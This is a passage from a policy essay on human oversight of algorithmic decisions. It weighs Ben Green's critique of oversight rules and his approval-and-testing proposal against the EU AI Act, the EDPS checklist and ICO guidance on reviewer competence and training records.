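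Green's larger complaint is that oversight rules make bad tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, at sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of warnings about it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it then has to be good enough to justify those changes. The court should have examined the score instead of relying on the judge's discretion.

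Oversight can also shift blame onto operators. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers, with the chief citing sloppy investigative work. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. He and the companies had more control over whether the police used such a system than the officer who received the match did.

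Green would not simply remove people and let algorithms decide. He wants an agency to justify a tool in writing before using it. It would first have to show that the tool doesn't cross a "red line", a use so unjust that greater accuracy could not make it acceptable. It would then consider how far the tool deserves trust and how much the decision depends on the circumstances of each case:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
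|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would have to test them together. Developers could first test volunteers recruited online, which is quick and harms nobody, and then the staff who would use the tool. The agency would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the tool before it went into use. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring how staff respond to the tool.

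### The case for keeping the rules

The evidence against human oversight is less uniform than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that child welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's errors. In a later small experiment, advanced radiology residents performed well when given badly wrong estimates. People seem to oversee a system better when they know the subject and have evidence the system doesn't have. A rule that requires competence and access to evidence is therefore more useful than one that only requires a person to be present.

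Besides improving accuracy, oversight rules give caseworkers the legal authority to correct obvious mistakes and give people outside the organisation a standard to enforce. The ICO could challenge employers only because the law distinguishes a manager who considers a candidate from one who just clicks "reject". Without that distinction, an employer could describe any click as a human decision.

Weaker oversight rules would not make agencies choose better tools either. Michigan's unemployment agency did great damage by letting software make fraud findings with no human involvement. Green would answer that the agency should never have adopted such software. That is right, but some bad tools will pass any approval process, and a claims examiner with time and authority could still catch some of their errors.

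His proposal has weaknesses. A small council may not be able to afford experiments, and staff who know they are taking part in a test are likely to be more careful than usual. Voters may also approve a tool that treats an unpopular minority badly. Since he writes about governments, his approval process would not apply to most employers, banks or private hospitals.

The two positions are closer than they appear, because Green opposes untested oversight more than oversight itself. The AI Act already combines human judgement with some bans. It prohibits systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. An officer can't make a banned tool lawful just by reviewing its output; she needs evidence from another source.

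The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) shares part of Green's view. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 for EU institutions, warns that oversight is no "silver bullet" and says that if a system often needs people to step in to prevent harm, the institution should fix it before putting it into use. Most laws still treat oversight as a safeguard unless someone shows that it has failed, whereas Green wants agencies to assume that it will fail until they have shown that it works.

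### Whether training records show competence

An attendance list is the easiest evidence of training to collect. Bundesnetzagentur recommends that organisations record the type, content, length and participants of their training, and evaluate it, but says that Article 4 does not require certificates or standardised courses. Mondaq likewise interprets the new article to mean that organisations should document training but need not certify anyone's competence.

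Such records may be enough for Article 4, which imposes a duty to take measures. They are much weaker evidence that a person can interpret an output. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial would have had a record of 20 hours' training, yet bad advice still lowered their scores. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calls the assignment and training of staff a poor proxy for the ability that Article 14 is meant to secure. A regulator can see that the training took place, but not whether the person could overrule the system when it mattered.

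A training record could count against an organisation. If a council has taught its caseworkers that checking an output takes three minutes and then gives them 500 a day, the record shows that it knew the checks would be inadequate.

The EDPS checklist comes closer to measuring competence. It suggests that institutions:

- train staff on known failures of the system, and review the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes
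- track how often staff detect errors as well as how often they override the system
- test staff's decisions without the system from time to time
- introduce deliberate anomalies, where this won't harm anyone, and record how accurately and quickly staff respond
- limit each operator's workload per shift, and let her halt the whole system without fear of reprisal
- check a sample of past decisions, for example a tenth of them, including both favourable and unfavourable ones.

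Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year with a system that is wrong 5 percent of the time. If reviewers worked out the right answer for a tenth of these decisions, they would find about 50 wrong outputs, enough to tell whether staff were catching roughly 70 percent of errors or only 40 percent. The sample would be too small to judge individuals, because each member of a team of ten would have handled only about five of the errors.

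But the checklist is a tool for self-assessment, and the EDPS says it is not a formal test of compliance. The ICO's guidance for audits has a similar gap. In *Human review*, the ICO expects organisations to give reviewers adequate training and a manageable caseload, and to log each override with the reason for it. It also describes "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to find out whether their input is meaningful. The results would be much better evidence of competence than an attendance list, but the ICO lists the exercise only as an option to consider.
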